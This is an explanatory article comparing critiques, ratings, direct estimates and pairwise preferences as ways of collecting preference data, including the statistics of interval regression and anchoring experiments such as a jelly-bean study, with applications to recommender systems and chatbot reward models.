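# Asking people to criticise rather than rate, and what it does to preference data

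## What it means to criticise, rate, estimate or compare

Preference data are records of what people think of things such as films, rented flats, product designs and chatbot answers. Researchers collect them to predict what someone will like, to choose the settings of a design, and to train AI systems. They usually ask people to score an item or choose between two. A smaller group of researchers asks people what is wrong with an item and turns the complaints into data. The question is whether complaints make better data than scores, and how much of a burden they place on the people who supply them.

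### One answer, five judgements

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle. The 320-word answer gives a sound method, but it starts with two paragraphs on the chemistry of hard water and leaves out rinsing the kettle afterwards. A reader could respond in any of these ways.

| Form | Response | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "3 out of 5" | A position on a fixed scale | The reason |
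| Direct estimate | "About 200 words too long" | Direction and amount | Every fault except length |
| Pairwise preference | "The other answer is slightly better" | The order of two answers | The reason, and whether either answer is any good |
| Directional critique | "Too long" | Direction | The amount, and every other fault |
| Written critique | "The steps work, but the chemistry delays them and I'd have drunk vinegar" | Reasons, for several faults at once | Any number, and usually how much each fault matters |

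A rating leaves out the reason behind it, and that reason can determine what to recommend next. Burke's *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering* gives the example of a viewer who dislikes the film *Die Hard*. A low score doesn't show whether the viewer found it too violent or not violent enough, and the two complaints call for opposite recommendations.

A rating also has no built-in point of comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that people find it hard to stay consistent when they judge items in isolation. Different readers can give the same answer a 3 or a 4, and one reader's standard may drift between Monday and Friday. In a pairwise preference, the other item is the reference point, so comparisons tend to be easier to give and less prone to bias. However, each comparison carries little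 information. If the rival kettle answer was shorter and also used numbered steps, we can't tell from the choice alone which feature made the reader prefer it, and a model trained on such choices can learn to favour the wrong one.

Direct estimates are the hardest for people to give, because the reader needs some idea of the right length before she can subtract. A directional critique, such as "too long", requires no subtraction. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (Medlar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a critique gives the direction of a desired change but not its size. If a reader says 320 words is too long, her ideal is somewhere below 320. One such critique is almost useless on its own, but many of them, from people who saw answers of different lengths, can be used to estimate an average ideal through interval regression, a statistical method for observations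 known only to lie above or below given values.

This method works only for qualities that an answer can have too much of as well as too little, such as length but not correctness. Seeing an answer of a particular length may also bias the reader's judgement towards that length, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### Directional critique, error marking and written critique

Writers on this subject use the word "critique" loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for any explicit judgement of a single piece of behaviour, often just good or bad. But a thumbs-down is a direct rating on a two-point scale. Calling it a critique makes it unclear whether the person has named a fault, which is the distinction that matters here.

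In a directional critique, the researcher normally picks the dimension beforehand and the person supplies the direction. Someone asked about length will answer about length, so the critique won't record the missing rinse.

Error marking lets the person point at specific faults. Our reader might highlight the two chemistry paragraphs as a minor fault and flag the missing rinse as a major one. Each mark has a location and often a severity, so a researcher can add the marks up into a score. The score leaves out merits, though, and an omission is awkward to mark because there are no words to highlight. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, judgements of small parts are generally easier for a system to learn from, because it doesn't have to work out which part led to the judgement, but people find them tedious to give.

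In a written critique, the person decides what to raise. That freedom makes it the richest of the three kinds of feedback and the hardest to use, since a person or a model must still turn the prose into data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training methods for language models, cites a finding that annotators need about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. It describes the extra time as modest given how much more detailed the information is. The extra time may be worthwhile, but only if the trained system can learn more from one paragraph than from three preferences, and the survey also says that fitting written feedback into the usual training process is not straightforward.

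Rewriting the answer is a separate act. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes it as a correction, which generally accompanies some other form of feedback.

### Accuracy, effort and reliability

Accuracy means closeness to the right answer. Sometimes researchers know that answer, as when Medlar and colleagues asked people about the number of jelly beans in a jar that the researchers had filled with 568. For matters of taste, researchers have no known answer to check against, so they need a substitute measure. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, let people choose an item with a search tool, then showed them every available option in detail and checked whether they switched. The fewer people switched, the more accurate the tool was judged to be. This measure assumes that the choice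 after a long review is the person's true favourite, which seems reasonable for a flat but less obvious for a song.

Effort includes time, pay and felt difficulty, which don't always increase together. *Rating*, an online survey with 348 users and 12,847 ratings, compared a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars and a 100-point slider, and found that people work harder on finer rating scales.

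How long people take to answer also depends heavily on when they are asked. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) had 153 people describe the films they like and also name five examples. The descriptions took a median of 67 seconds and the five films 174, and the two kinds of data led to recommendations of comparable quality. But when the same people wrote a second description with their five chosen films in front of them, they took 152 seconds, and the recommendations were no better.

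The study gives some reason to doubt that complaints are especially informative. Participants also described the films they dislike, but adding these descriptions to the likes did not meaningfully improve recommendations. Recommendations based on dislikes alone were no better than recommending whatever was popular. However, these were general distastes ("horror is scary"), and a complaint about a particular film shown to the viewer might be more informative.

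Reliability is agreement, either between people or between one person's repeated judgements. *Determination of the Duplicated CYP2D6 Allele Using Real-Time PCR Signal*, a genetics study, measured it separately from accuracy. Reviewers read test signals to work out which version of a gene a patient carried in duplicate. Accuracy was the share of cases a reviewer got right, excluding those where the reviewer asked for further sequencing. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of reviewers, then had each reviewer repeat the exercise with the cases in a different order.

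The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches they would produce by chance.

| | B: too long | B: not too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: too long** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **A: not too long** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each of them chooses "too long" 40% of the time. If they did so at random, both would choose it on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of answers and both would reject it on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which gives a chance agreement $p_e$ of 0.52. Then

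$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa, used for ordered scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two raters.

Correcting for chance can reduce high agreement to a kappa near zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.027. Nearly all the responses were the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. The low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, because with so little variation in the records, they had hardly any opportunity to show that they could tell cases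 apart.

High kappas also need careful interpretation, because researchers can raise them by discarding data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked three to five annotators to compare the same two chatbot answers and state how strongly they preferred one. Keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropping pairs where even those three lay far apart, raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it further, to 0.878. This filtering may be good practice for training, since a model learns little from contradictory labels, but the annotators had not become more consistent, and the final figure describes only the remaining pairs.

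Even a genuine kappa of 1 would not establish accuracy. Two annotators who both skim and mistake length for thoroughness can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The same dataset may contain a shared bias, since annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour what they read last. If people do favour what they read last, that habit increases agreement between annotators while making their judgements less accurate.

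Low agreement is just as ambiguous. If a question has a right answer, a person who gives two different verdicts on the same item must be wrong at least once, so poor self-agreement limits the accuracy of single judgements. But two people judging a matter of taste may disagree because they want different things.

### From judgements to a trained model

Chatbot developers use these judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a language model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good people would find an answer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people could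 not score every answer fast enough to keep up with training.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a reward $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. If the preferred answer already leads by 1, this penalty is about 0.31. If it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31, and training adjusts the rewards more.

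The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so a choice between two dreadful answers looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones. Wang and colleagues let annotators say that neither answer was valid, but then had to leave those verdicts out. The basic formula also does not represent the strength of a preference.

A reward model can instead learn from ratings, with training that reduces the squared difference between its predicted score and the score people gave. Ratings record how good an answer is in absolute terms but lose distinctions finer than the scale. In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators rated both answers from 1 to 5 before comparing them, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores they still consistently preferred one answer. Overall, the correlation between the preference and the difference in ratings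 was 0.90, though it may be this high partly because annotators did not want to contradict the ratings they had just given.

Neither method has an obvious slot for "too long", let alone for a paragraph of complaint.

### Critiquing in recommender systems

Search and recommendation tools used people's complaints long before chatbots did. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) traces the idea to a 1982 proposal by Williams and Tou for helping novices query databases. The best-known early form of the idea is the FindMe family of systems. A FindMe system displays an item, the user asks for something similar but cheaper or quieter, and the system retrieves another. *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1996) presented one for finding rental apartments in Chicago, and *The FindMe Approach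 to Assisted Browsing* followed in 1997.

The case for asking people to criticise options rests on the view, put forward by Pu and Chen, that people do not know all their preferences until they see one violated. A traveller may not think about the connecting airport until she sees an itinerary that goes through one she hates. Asking questions too early can even create false preferences. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a student who wants unfurnished housing and has no view on the type. Asked whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, and so steer the search away from the studio that would have suited her best.

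However, the tool has to keep earlier critiques when it responds to a new one. In the same example, the student wants somewhere cheap, unfurnished and within ten minutes of the university. The tool shows her a furnished room at 400 francs. She objects to the furniture and gets an apartment at 600, fourteen minutes away. She objects to the distance and gets one at 800. She objects to the price, and the tool returns her to the apartment at 600, even though an unfurnished studio at the same price, five minutes away, is also on the list. A tool that stored her earlier critiques would find the studio. Later "example-critiquing" systems therefore add each critique to an explicit model of the user's preferences.

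*Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) compared example-critiquing with filling in a form of desired features. Critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy for slightly more effort. This may be due as much to seeing examples as to criticising them, because people fill in a form before they have seen any options, whereas they rate or critique an actual item.

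Burke's study comes closer to comparing critiques with ratings. It used about 50,000 sessions from Entree, an online restaurant guide whose users could ask for somewhere "cheaper", "nicer", "livelier" and so on. Burke used the behaviour of similar users to predict which of seven restaurants a user had chosen, where the user had rejected the other six. One version of the method treated every critique as a dislike. Another kept the critiques' meanings by using a hand-made table that counted "cheaper" and "nicer" as opposites and "nicer" and "quieter" as partly alike. Given only four of a user's reactions, the version with the table predicted correctly more than 95% of the time, far more often than the version without it.

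A further variant also kept the meanings of the critiques but matched only users who had made exactly the same critique of the same restaurant, and it did not significantly beat the flattened ratings. So the reasons were useful only once someone had worked out how they relate to one another. No one in this study rated a restaurant. Burke derived the dislikes from critiques and counted the last restaurant in a session as a success, although the user may have given up.

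This literature seems to lack a user study in which people critique some items and rate others, with accuracy and effort measured for both. In the closest study, which favoured rating, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) had 32 people order holidays with several techniques, including a navigational one. Participants liked the traditional rating of properties best, and it produced one of the orderings that matched their preferences most closely, at least with the ranking algorithm the researchers used.

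## How "too much" and "too little" become a number

Entree and similar guides used a critique to steer one person's search. When a traveller calls a ticket too expensive, for example, a search tool can rule out every more expensive ticket. Medlar and colleagues instead pool critiques from many people to find one good setting for a design, a method they call collective criticism. If one person finds 450 too much and another finds 500 too little, no single setting satisfies both, so the researcher has to treat each critique as evidence about an average.

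### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know how long a chatbot's instructions for mending a bicycle puncture should be. Collective criticism would go as follows.

1. Choose one parameter, here the number of words, and a range worth testing, perhaps 100 to 1,000. Medlar and colleagues mostly found their ranges by trial and error.
2. For each reader, draw a length at random, with every value in the range equally likely.
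3. Let the reader try instructions of that length. She doesn't need to know the number.
4. Ask whether they were too long or too short.
5. Record the answer as an interval. "Too long" at 450 words means an ideal of 450 or less, and "too short" means 450 or more.

Statisticians call these intervals censored. Readers don't say how much too long the text is, but because its length is drawn at random, the shares who say "too long" at 300, 500 and 700 words show where readers' ideal lengths lie.

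The wording in step 4 has to match the direction of the parameter. In a study of the video game Tetris, Medlar and colleagues varied the delay before a falling piece drops by one row, so a game that was too slow had a delay that was too high. Some wordings would not work at all, such as asking whether the puncture instructions were "too hard to follow". Cramped and rambling text are both hard to follow, so a yes wouldn't tell the developer which was the problem.

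### From answers to a likelihood

Interval regression assumes that each reader has an ideal length, and that these ideals follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, called the spread below. The developer wants to know $\mu$. A reader who sees $x$ words says "too long" if her ideal is below $x$, so

$$P(\text{too long at } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{too short at } x) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

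where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of their probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln L(\mu,\sigma) = \sum_{\text{too long}} \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sum_{\text{too short}} \ln\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The first sum is larger when the mean $\mu$ is well below the lengths that readers called too long, and the second is larger when $\mu$ is well above the lengths they called too short. The estimate is the value of $\mu$ that maximises the total.

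Medlar and colleagues' full formula has two more terms. One covers intervals with two ends, such as "between 0 and 450" for a quantity that can't be negative, and uses the difference between two values of $\Phi$. The other covers exact values, which would arise if people could answer "just right". Medlar and colleagues had no such answers, and in their experience people rarely insist that a setting is perfect. Treating "just right" as exact would also overstate what the reader knows, because someone content with 400 words might be equally content with 380.

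Now take five readers and fix the spread at 100 words. The table gives the probability of each answer under two candidate means.

| Length shown | Answer | Probability if the mean is 500 | Probability if the mean is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Too short ("more") | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 350 | Too short ("more") | 0.933 | 0.994 |
| 500 | Too short ("more") | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 450 | Too long ("less") | 0.309 | 0.067 |
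| 700 | Too long ("less") | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| **Product** | | **0.140** | **0.047** |

For example, if the mean ideal length is 500 words, then 350 words is 1.5 spreads below it, and the chance of "too short" is $1-\Phi(-1.5) = 0.933$. The answers together are three times as probable under a mean of 500 as under 600, mainly because a reader who finds 450 words too long would be unusual if the mean were 600. Under a mean of 400, their probability is 0.074. They are most probable under a mean of about 485.

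The "regression" part lets the mean depend on other variables. The developer could replace $\mu$ with $\beta_0 + \beta_1 c$, where $c$ is 1 for experienced cyclists and 0 for everyone else, and learn how much shorter the instructions for cyclists should be. Medlar and colleagues did this with types of photograph and the skill of Tetris players.

### Why the answers have to conflict

A real study also has to estimate the spread, which it can do only because readers contradict one another. One of the five found 450 words too long, while another found 500 too short. If the reader shown 450 words had said "too short" instead, everyone shown 500 words or fewer would have wanted more and the reader shown 700 would have wanted less, so their answers would not be enough to estimate the spread.

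| Assumed spread | Likelihood of the original answers (mean 475) | Likelihood of the consistent answers (mean 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

With consistent answers, the likelihood keeps rising as the spread shrinks towards zero, so the spread has no best value. The mean is also poorly determined, since with a tiny spread 520 and 680 fit as well as 600. Readers may agree closely, or five lengths may have been too few to reveal their disagreement, and we can't tell which from the data.

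Engineers who test explosives have the same problem. They stress each specimen once and record only whether it responds. *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (2020) states that a unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists only if the stress levels that produced a response overlap with those that didn't. Roediger (2020), in *Gonogo*, describes software that therefore uses the first phase of a test to produce this overlap and then refines the estimates.

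Once there is overlap, two thresholds (the values people judge) are enough to recover both the mean and the standard deviation, as *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (Kumar and Vatedka, 2025) shows. Say 31% of readers find 400 words too long and 84% find 700 too long. On a normal curve, those shares put 400 half a standard deviation below the mean and 700 one standard deviation above it. The 300 words between them equal 1.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 200 words and the mean is 500.

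This spread combines real differences in taste with each reader's own uncertainty, and one critique per person isn't enough to separate them. Medlar and colleagues collected several critiques from each person in their image and Tetris studies, and gave each person a separate offset in the model.

### What a critique loses against a direct estimate

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. With many observations, the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by their total information. If people can state their ideals directly, each number carries information $1/\sigma^2$ about the mean.

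For a critique, let $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold, in spreads. If $\mu$ rises slightly, the chance of "too long" falls at the rate $\phi(z)/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. A single yes-or-no answer has variance $\Phi(z)[1-\Phi(z)]$. Information is the squared rate divided by this variance:

$$I(x) = \frac{\phi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\,\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}$$

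When the threshold is at the mean, $\phi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$ and the variance is $1/4$, so the information is $(2/\pi)/\sigma^2$, about 64% of what a direct estimate provides. It takes about 157 critiques to match 100 direct estimates, and more if the thresholds are further from the mean.

| Distance of threshold from the mean | Share giving the commoner answer | Information relative to a direct estimate | Critiques needed per direct estimate |
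|---|---|---|---|
| 0 spreads | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 spread | 84% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2 spreads | 98% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 3 spreads | 99.9% | 0.015 | 69 |

If the mean is 485 words and the spread is 100, the answer at 500 words provides 0.63 times as much information as a direct estimate, and the answer at 200 words provides 0.02 times as much. All five answers together provide about as much information as 1.7 direct estimates, so the standard error is about 77 words.

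The 64% figure also overstates how much information the procedure as described provides, because it assumes that every threshold is placed at the mean, which is what the researcher is trying to find. For thresholds drawn at random, Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, average the information over the distribution of draws. If the range is ten spreads wide and the mean lies well inside it, the average is about 0.18, so it takes five to six critiques to match one direct estimate.

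### When critiques could still win

This assumes that the critic privately forms the same number she would have given as a direct estimate, then compares it with the threshold. If she does, asking for the number is never worse than asking for a critique, because a researcher could always turn the number into a critique afterwards.

People don't seem to work this way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each for 100 people. In each task, some people gave numbers and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, which in all seven tasks contained more errors than the direct picks, or more disagreement where no right answer existed. The gap was small for advertising taglines (31% against 29%) but large for distances between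 cities (46% against 17%). Picking was also quicker in every task, though partly because one choice covered two items.

This supports directional critiques only indirectly. People can compare two journeys without any sense of how long a mile is, but they need that sense to judge whether a journey is longer than 500 miles.

Under the formula, with every threshold at the mean, critiques give more information than direct estimates if the direct estimates have more than $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times the spread of the judgements behind the critiques. If the thresholds are random over a range ten times as wide as the spread of those judgements, the direct estimates would have to be about 2.3 times as spread out. At equal spread, a critique with its threshold at the mean gives more information per minute if it takes less than 64% of the time needed for a direct estimate. Medlar and colleagues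 found similar averages from the two formats when people judged the number of jelly beans in a jar.

A few extreme estimates don't justify switching to critiques, because the researcher could take the median of the direct estimates, which is far less sensitive to outliers than the average. Kipnis and Duchi prove that, for normally distributed judgements and large samples, the best possible yes-or-no scheme is exactly as precise as that median.

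The case for critiques is stronger when people give biased numbers or can't give one at all. Surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods, such as cleaner air, use the same statistics. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) reports that open questions in these surveys attract many zeros, some of them strategic, and that collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias. In Tetris, hardly any player could name her ideal delay in milliseconds, but critiques from 50 players gave an average of about 315.

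### What the method assumes

Collective criticism handles one parameter at a time. Medlar and colleagues give the example of a game whose feel depends on the speeds of both the characters and the projectiles. If the best value of one depends on the other, "too fast" may be a complaint about the combination, and an average for either speed alone could mislead. The method also needs a trade-off with a best point inside the range. Otherwise, nearly everyone will give the same answer at every threshold, and the estimate will fall outside the range.

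The errors must be roughly normal on the scale the researcher uses. In the image study, the setting that controlled how strongly a photograph resembled a mosaic varied by a factor of a thousand, so Medlar and colleagues used its logarithm. Carson and Hanemann advise against the normal distribution for most prices because it implies that some people would pay less than nothing. A divided public is harder to handle. If half of readers want 200 words and half want 800, the estimated mean will be near 500, which suits neither group.

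Finally, people have to answer honestly and fairly carefully. Random answers draw the estimate towards the middle of the range, wherever the true mean is. A careless answer at an extreme threshold distorts the estimate especially badly. In the puncture example, with the spread held at 100, a mistaken "too long" at 200 words would pull on the estimated mean more than 400 times as hard as the correct answer there. Medlar and colleagues recruited people in person at a conference, in university corridors and in a library, and acknowledge that the method has no protection against bots or bored workers on crowdsourcing sites.

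Anchoring may matter less than one would expect. Suppose a reader's ideal is 400 words, and seeing 600 raises it to 450. She still says "too long", because her ideal has moved only part of the way to 600. The shift would distort a direct estimate given afterwards, but it can't reverse the critique. The critique goes wrong only if the threshold affects her answer in some other way, for instance if she assumes the expert chose 600 and doesn't like to object.

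### Choosing better thresholds

Medlar and colleagues recognise that asking about very high or very low settings becomes wasteful once some evidence has come in. According to Carson and Hanemann, price surveys have a further problem because people shown an implausible cost ignore it and answer about one they find reasonable, so the recorded threshold isn't the one they judged. Carson and Hanemann favour four to six thresholds, chosen from pilot data to span the expected quartiles.

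A researcher can also move the thresholds as answers arrive. Kipnis and Duchi analyse a simple rule in which the researcher starts with a guess, asks one person about it, moves it up a little after "too low" or down a little after "too high", and asks the next person about the new value. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the efficiency of the average of all the values tried approaches the 64% limit as the sample grows. In large samples, a single adjustment is enough. An early group judges the initial guess, and everyone else judges the resulting estimate. Kumar and Vatedka extend this to an unknown spread by giving the early group two thresholds.

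Adaptive thresholds matter most when the researcher has little idea where the mean lies. In *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, Lau and Scarlett (2026) ask how many yes-or-no answers guarantee a given accuracy, without assuming normality. If the researcher fixes all thresholds in advance, the number grows in proportion to the width of the plausible range, measured in spreads, because enough thresholds must lie near every place the mean could be. If the thresholds adapt, the number of extra answers needed for a wider range grows only with the logarithm of its width, much as repeated halving finds a name in a phone book. Seven halvings narrow a range 100 spreads wide to less than one spread.

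For collective criticism, Medlar and colleagues propose Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) explains that it selects each action in proportion to the current probability that the action is the best. Here the action is the choice of threshold. The researcher starts with a broad distribution of beliefs about the mean, draws the next threshold from it, collects a critique, updates the distribution and draws again. After the five puncture answers, the next length would usually fall between about 330 and 640 words instead of anywhere from 100 to 1,000. After 100 well-placed answers, it would usually fall within 25 words of the estimate.

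The Tetris study already used a cruder version for each player. If a player found a delay of 300 milliseconds too slow, the next game's delay came from between 100 and 300 milliseconds. This needs fewer questions, but a mistaken first answer confines the player's later games to the wrong side of the first delay.

Thompson sampling also has drawbacks. The researcher must choose the model before seeing the data, and Medlar and colleagues warn that a needlessly complicated model can waste answers. As the thresholds approach the mean, the answers also stop providing information about the spread, because half of people say "too high" at the mean whether the spread is 10 or 1,000. By the same derivation as before, the best thresholds for learning the spread are about one and a half spreads above and below the mean, so a researcher who wants to know how much people disagree should keep some questions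 there.

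## Experiments comparing critiques with direct estimates

Medlar and colleagues tried collective criticism in three studies, in which people judged a jar of jelly beans, photographs redrawn as mosaics, and games of Tetris. Only the jelly bean study had a known right answer, and it was the only one in which the same people gave both critiques and direct estimates.

### The jelly-bean experiment

Medlar and colleagues showed 60 people at a conference a jar containing 568 beans and asked whether it held more or fewer than a randomly chosen number. Each person then gave their own estimate.

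| | Critiques | Direct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 454.96 | 465.52 |
| 95% confidence interval | 382.97 to 526.95 | 409.98 to 521.05 |
| Width of the interval | 144 | 111 |
| Shortfall from 568 | 113 (20%) | 102 (18%) |

The two averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.796), and 47 of the 60 people found the critique less demanding. Medlar and colleagues conclude that critiques are as accurate as direct estimates.

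"As inaccurate" would be a better description. Both intervals end well below 568, so an unlucky sample of 60 people is an unlikely explanation. People underestimated the number of beans, and asking more of them would have produced a narrower interval around the wrong number. This is a familiar problem with jar-guessing contests. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) analyses a similar contest with candies and concludes that the guessers were definitely biased. In *The dot-guessing game* (2012), Horton asked people how many dots an image contained, and the average guess was more accurate than most individual guesses. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so it can't correct a mistake that most people share.

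The p-value doesn't establish equality either, because data that fit the assumption of no difference may also fit a sizeable one. If the 0.796 comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the gap between the averages has a standard error of about 41 beans. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from critiques averaging 91 beans lower than estimates to 70 beans higher. An equivalence test would be more appropriate, because it treats two methods as equal only if the data rule out a gap larger than a margin fixed beforehand. With a margin of 57 beans, a tenth of the jar, this experiment fails the test. Even if the two methods agreed perfectly, a researcher would need roughly 270 people for an 80% chance of passing it.

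The critique interval is also about 30% wider than the interval for direct estimates. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, critiques would need about 1.7 times as many people to match it, or 101 instead of 60. That is surprisingly few, because by the information formula critiques should need at least 1.57 times as many people even with every threshold exactly at the mean, and random thresholds should do worse. Perhaps the range of x was fairly narrow, or perhaps people's judgements were less scattered when they compared than when they estimated. Less scatter would be a real advantage for critiques, but interval widths based on 60 people are too rough for us to tell which explanation is right.

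The result on effort is stronger. Forty-seven out of 60 is 78%, and given sampling error, the share in similar groups is probably between 66% and 87%. However, Medlar and colleagues recorded how demanding people found the questions, not how long they took to answer. Because critiques require 1.7 times as many answers, they would save time only if each took less than about 60% as long as an estimate. They may be that quick, but the researcher also has to find each person, explain the task and let them look at the jar, which probably takes longer than answering either question. If so, the method that needs 41 more people takes more time overall.

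### Estimates that follow a critique

People always gave their free estimate after seeing a random number and judging whether the answer was above or below it. Anchoring could therefore have pulled the estimates towards that number and changed their spread. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (2024), Holm, Samahita and colleagues ran a pre-registered online experiment with 732 people and found that anchoring affected the variance and skewness of people's beliefs as well as the mean. Both the 465.52 and the width of its interval might have been different if people had been asked for an estimate straight away.

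A bigger problem is that people may have kept their estimates consistent with their critiques. Tam (2014), in a psychology thesis, proposes that people faced with a number first decide whether the true value is above or below it, and then give an estimate that fits this decision. Someone who has just said that the jar holds fewer than 600 beans is unlikely to estimate 700. If all 60 people behaved this way, Medlar and colleagues could have worked out every critique from the estimate and the threshold. The critiques would contain the same information as the estimates in less detail, and interval regression should recover much the same average from them as long as the estimates are roughly normal. The close match would then be a useful check on the statistics, but it would be little evidence that people who give only critiques arrive at the same answer as people who give only estimates.

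Finding that out requires separate groups. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, used a design that comes close. One group estimated a set of uncertain quantities without seeing any numbers. The researchers took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as thresholds, then asked other people whether the true value was higher or lower than one of these thresholds before asking them to estimate it. They were mainly interested in these later estimates, but they also found that the higher-or-lower judgement, which collective criticism uses as its data, was biased in a way that resembled anchoring.

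### What happens with separate groups

The fullest figures come from Hanemann and Krosnick's *Testing and Calibrating the Measurement of Nonmarket Values for Oil Spills* (2006). The report is mainly about what people would pay to prevent pollution, but it includes experiments on factual questions with students at Ohio State University. The students answered 24 questions, with thresholds set at six percentiles of open-ended estimates from an earlier group. Some were asked "Is the true value greater than this?" and others "Is it less than this?"

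If the students had privately formed the same kind of estimate as the earlier group and compared it with the threshold, 8% of them should have placed the value above the 92nd percentile. The table shows how they answered for quantities they knew little about, such as the speed of a house cat.

| Threshold, as a percentile of the free estimates | Expected share placing the value above it | Share answering yes to "greater than?" | Share not answering yes to "less than?" |
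|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 92% | 82% | 85% |
| 18th | 82% | 78% | 79% |
| 38th | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| 62nd | 38% | 56% | 63% |
| 82nd | 18% | 46% | 51% |
| 92nd | 8% | 36% | 40% |

At low thresholds the answers are close to what the free estimates would predict, but at high thresholds they are very different. More than a third of the students thought the value was above a number that hardly anyone in the earlier group had exceeded. Students divided evenly at about the 74th percentile of the free estimates with the first wording and the 83rd with the second, whereas they would have divided evenly at the 50th if the two methods agreed. A researcher using these answers would therefore get a much higher typical value than one using the free estimates.

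A habit of saying yes can't explain this. It would have raised the share answering yes under both wordings, making the two shares add up to more than 100% at each threshold. Hanemann and Krosnick tested for this and found no sign of it, and in several cases the shares added up to significantly less than 100%.

They suggest that people draw on the norms of conversation, an explanation that fits better, though they didn't test it directly. If a questioner who seems to know the answer asks whether the population of Afghanistan is more than 23 million, the listener may take the number as a hint. Someone who has no idea how fast a cat runs has little else to base an answer on. So the earlier argument that a threshold can pull someone's ideal towards it without reversing her critique holds only if she already has an ideal.

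On facts the students knew something about, such as the number of students at their university, the even split moved down to about the 68th percentile. On facts about their own lives, such as how many siblings they had, the average discrepancy was only three or four percentage points. Hanemann and Krosnick treat this as evidence that the two methods agree more closely when people are more certain. But the discrepancy at single thresholds was as large as 26 points, and the average was small because errors at the low end cancelled those at the high end. Some of these errors may have occurred because a person with exactly two siblings must answer no to both "more than two?" and "less than two?"

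This pattern makes the jelly-bean result harder to interpret. People know little about how many beans are in a jar, and the researcher plainly knows the count, so the students' behaviour suggests that critiques should come out above estimates. They came out 11 beans below. The shared order of questions may have hidden the difference, because people who took the number as a hint in their critique could have relied on it again in their estimate. The thresholds may also have been too low to have much effect. Either way, the jar may be a poor stand-in for preferences. Medlar and colleagues needed a question with a right answer, but people are the authority on their own tastes and have less reason to take the number as a hint when asked about them.

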